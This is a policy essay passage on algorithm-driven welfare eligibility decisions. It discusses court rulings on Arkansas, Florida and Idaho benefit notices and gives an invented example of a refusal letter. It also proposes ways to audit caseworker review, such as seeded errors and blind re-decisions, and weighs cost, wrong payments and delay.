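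In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement about home care hours with an algorithm, and almost half of the people in the programme lost hours. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues) describes Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. His weekly hours fell from 56 to 32 although his condition had not changed.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court ordered the state to explain reductions in plain terms. The notices had to refer specifically to the method and be "as specific as reasonably practicable" about the person's health, according to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Ledgerwood and others sued separately in state court because the department had not mentioned the new method when it consulted the public on its rule, a defect that better notices would not have cured.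 The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

*Elder* concerned the tool that Arkansas adopted next. Three people appealed on time and asked to keep their care until the hearing, as the law allowed. The state cut it anyway, and they went without it for two to three months. They alleged that the state's computers ended or reduced benefits within ten days of a notice whether or not anyone had appealed. The state called the cuts a mistake. The appeals court let the case proceed and held that the right to adequate notice was clearly established. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that each of the three received $120,000. An eligibility system therefore needs payment software that takes account of appeals, as well as a letter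 that explains how to make one.

The most recent ruling involves a situation much like the invented household's. Florida had sent families letters ending their Medicaid for excess income, and a federal judge called the letters "incorrect, confusing, misleading". She ordered the state to include in its letters the household size and income it had used, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld her ruling on 4 November 2026, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. A household that sees "$3,000" in a letter and knows its wages are $2,700 can work out that the agency counted the travel money.

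Courts differ over whether the letter must mention software. Brown and colleagues found that the Arkansas court required it, while courts in Idaho and West Virginia did not. The Australian Government's *Contestability* guidance advises agencies to tell people when AI materially influenced an action that affects their rights, and to have someone who can answer a court's questions about what the system did.

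These American rulings mainly protect people who already receive a benefit, and even they may have no remedy in federal court. In 2025 the appeals court that decided *Elder* dismissed a Nebraska woman's challenge to her Medicaid termination notice because she had not alleged a continuing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. The Arkansas plaintiffs avoided this problem because the state would reassess them every year.

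### A refusal notice

Ruiz's letter could read as follows. The section numbers belong to the invented statute.

> I have refused your application of 2 March. I am Ana Ruiz, a caseworker at the Northside office, and I made this decision on 24 March under section 12 of the Benefit Act. Under section 5, a household of three can have a gross income of up to $2,900 a month and a net income of up to $2,250. Net income is gross income minus 20% of earnings. I counted three people in your household, $2,700 in wages and a $300 travel payment. Both amounts are on page 1 of your February pay slip. Your gross income is $3,000 and your net income is $2,400. I counted the $300 because your employer wrote on 9 March that it pays this amount to every worker, whatever they spend on travel. You told us on 11 March that you walk to work. If you had travel costs for work, you can send us receipts or a list of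 journeys. Software copied the figures from your pay slip and did the arithmetic. I read the pay slip and your employer's letter myself. If you disagree, you can ask for a review by 24 April by telephone, in writing or at any office. Someone who has not worked on your case will decide it again, and you can ask to speak to them in person. You can see your whole file free of charge and bring someone to help you. You can also apply again at any time.

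The fourth paragraph matters most because it identifies the disputed finding and the evidence that could change it. If the letter gave only the rule and the total, the household would have to guess what evidence to send.

Some people could not use even this letter. One service coordinator told the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho that most of her clients could not read the budget notice and that none could prepare an appeal without substantial help. Winmill ordered the state to make sure, before it confirmed a cut, that a competent person had committed to helping the participant. He also ordered the state to let people use their scored assessment booklets at hearings, which it had refused to do partly because of the publisher's copyright.

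### Checking that review is real

Suppose the office receives 10,000 applications a month. The program grants 7,000 without help, and caseworkers grant another 600 and refuse 2,400.

Each month, the agency should add copies of closed files to the ordinary queue, each with one **seeded error**. One copy might contain a different worker's pay slip, and another might list wages of $3,700 where the document has $2,700. The copies must not be able to trigger a letter or a payment. Half of the errors should hurt the household and half should favour it, because a caseworker who looks only for hidden income will miss the errors that hurt it. Caseworkers should know that the agency runs these tests, but not which files it uses. A log of the pages they opened helps show whether they caught an error by reading carefully or by luck.

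Each month, a second person should decide 100 refused cases without seeing the first decision, and a third person should settle any disagreements. The sample must also include automatic grants, since no official has looked at most of those files.

Reversal rates on appeal are easy to collect but also easy to misread, because they cover only the cases that somebody appealed. Before Idaho abolished reconsideration, 62% of the budgets that staff reconsidered went up. That figure was a good reason to test the software, which the state had built from 733 usable records out of 3,512 and had never checked for insufficient budgets.

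Suppose 120 people appeal in the invented office and 60 win. Those 60 reversals are 50% of appeals but only 2.5% of refusals. If the blind reviewers find that 10 of their 100 refusals were wrong, the office is probably making about 240 wrong refusals a month, and appeals correct 60 of them. The other 180 households don't appear in the appeal statistics. A falling reversal rate can also mean that appeals have become harder, so the office should record the reason for each reversal. A reversal on the same documents suggests a careless first decision, while one based on a new receipt may mean that nobody asked for the receipt earlier.

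### Cost, wrong payments and delay

Assigning two caseworkers to each likely refusal takes less staff time than deciding every application by hand, as long as the program can grant more than half of the applications alone. If one official needs half an hour for a file, deciding all 10,000 applications by hand takes 5,000 hours a month. In this design, the program's 7,000 grants take no staff time and the other 3,000 files take at most an hour each, so the total is at most 3,000 hours. Automatic refusals will always cost less than this design, but some of that saving comes from eligible households that are wrongly refused and never appeal.

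Agencies sometimes overstate how hard it is to improve their notices. Florida had said it could not fix its Medicaid notices, but it did so within months of the court order, according to *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026).

The objection about wrong payments is stronger, because the design has staff review refusals and lets most wrong grants through. Whether to check grants too depends on how many are wrong. Suppose a wrong grant costs $2,400 before the next renewal, a check costs $20 in staff time, and checkers catch half of the errors. Checking 1,000 grants then costs $20,000 and pays for itself only if at least 17 of them are wrong. To be fairly confident that its error rate is below that level, an office would need to sample about 180 grants and find no errors. If one group, such as self-employed people, has a much higher error rate, the program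 can send that group's files to caseworkers. The office should also check a few grants at random before payment, or dishonest applicants will learn what passes.

SNAP's federal penalties are based on wrong grants but not wrong refusals, so an American state that adopted this design could incur penalties for treating applicants more fairly.

Delay does the most harm to the 600 households that qualify but aren't approved automatically. They wait in the same queue as the likely refusals, and managers may neglect that queue because the automatic approvals keep the average waiting time low. The agency should apply the same deadline to both groups and publish their waiting times separately. Even people who don't qualify need an answer, because they can't appeal or plan without one.

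Some regulators also distrust human judgement more than software. When a court blocked the Arkansas algorithm, federal Medicaid officials would not let the state return to nurses' discretion, which they called "subjective", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. That objection is weaker for an income test, because Ruiz finds facts and does not set the limits. For home care hours, an agency would need written standards for its officials as well.

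### A cleaner paid in cash

The design works badly for a woman who cleans four homes for cash. She has no pay slip, her hours change every week, and two of her clients won't write a letter because they have never reported her wages. Because the model has nothing to cite, the engine returns "criterion not shown" for income, and her file goes into the slow queue even if she earns $1,400 a month and plainly qualifies.

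A caseworker can interview her, look at her bank deposits and accept a signed statement. But the result then depends on whether the caseworker believes her, and the checks on review are weak here. Planting an error in a document does not test how well a caseworker interviews, and a second official who reads the notes may reach a different answer without either being clearly wrong. The agency could accept a signed statement when an applicant explains why no documents exist, and check a sample of these cases later. It would then pay some people who had understated their earnings. If it insists on documents, it will refuse people like her, and the file will show that an authorised official decided each case correctly on the evidence.
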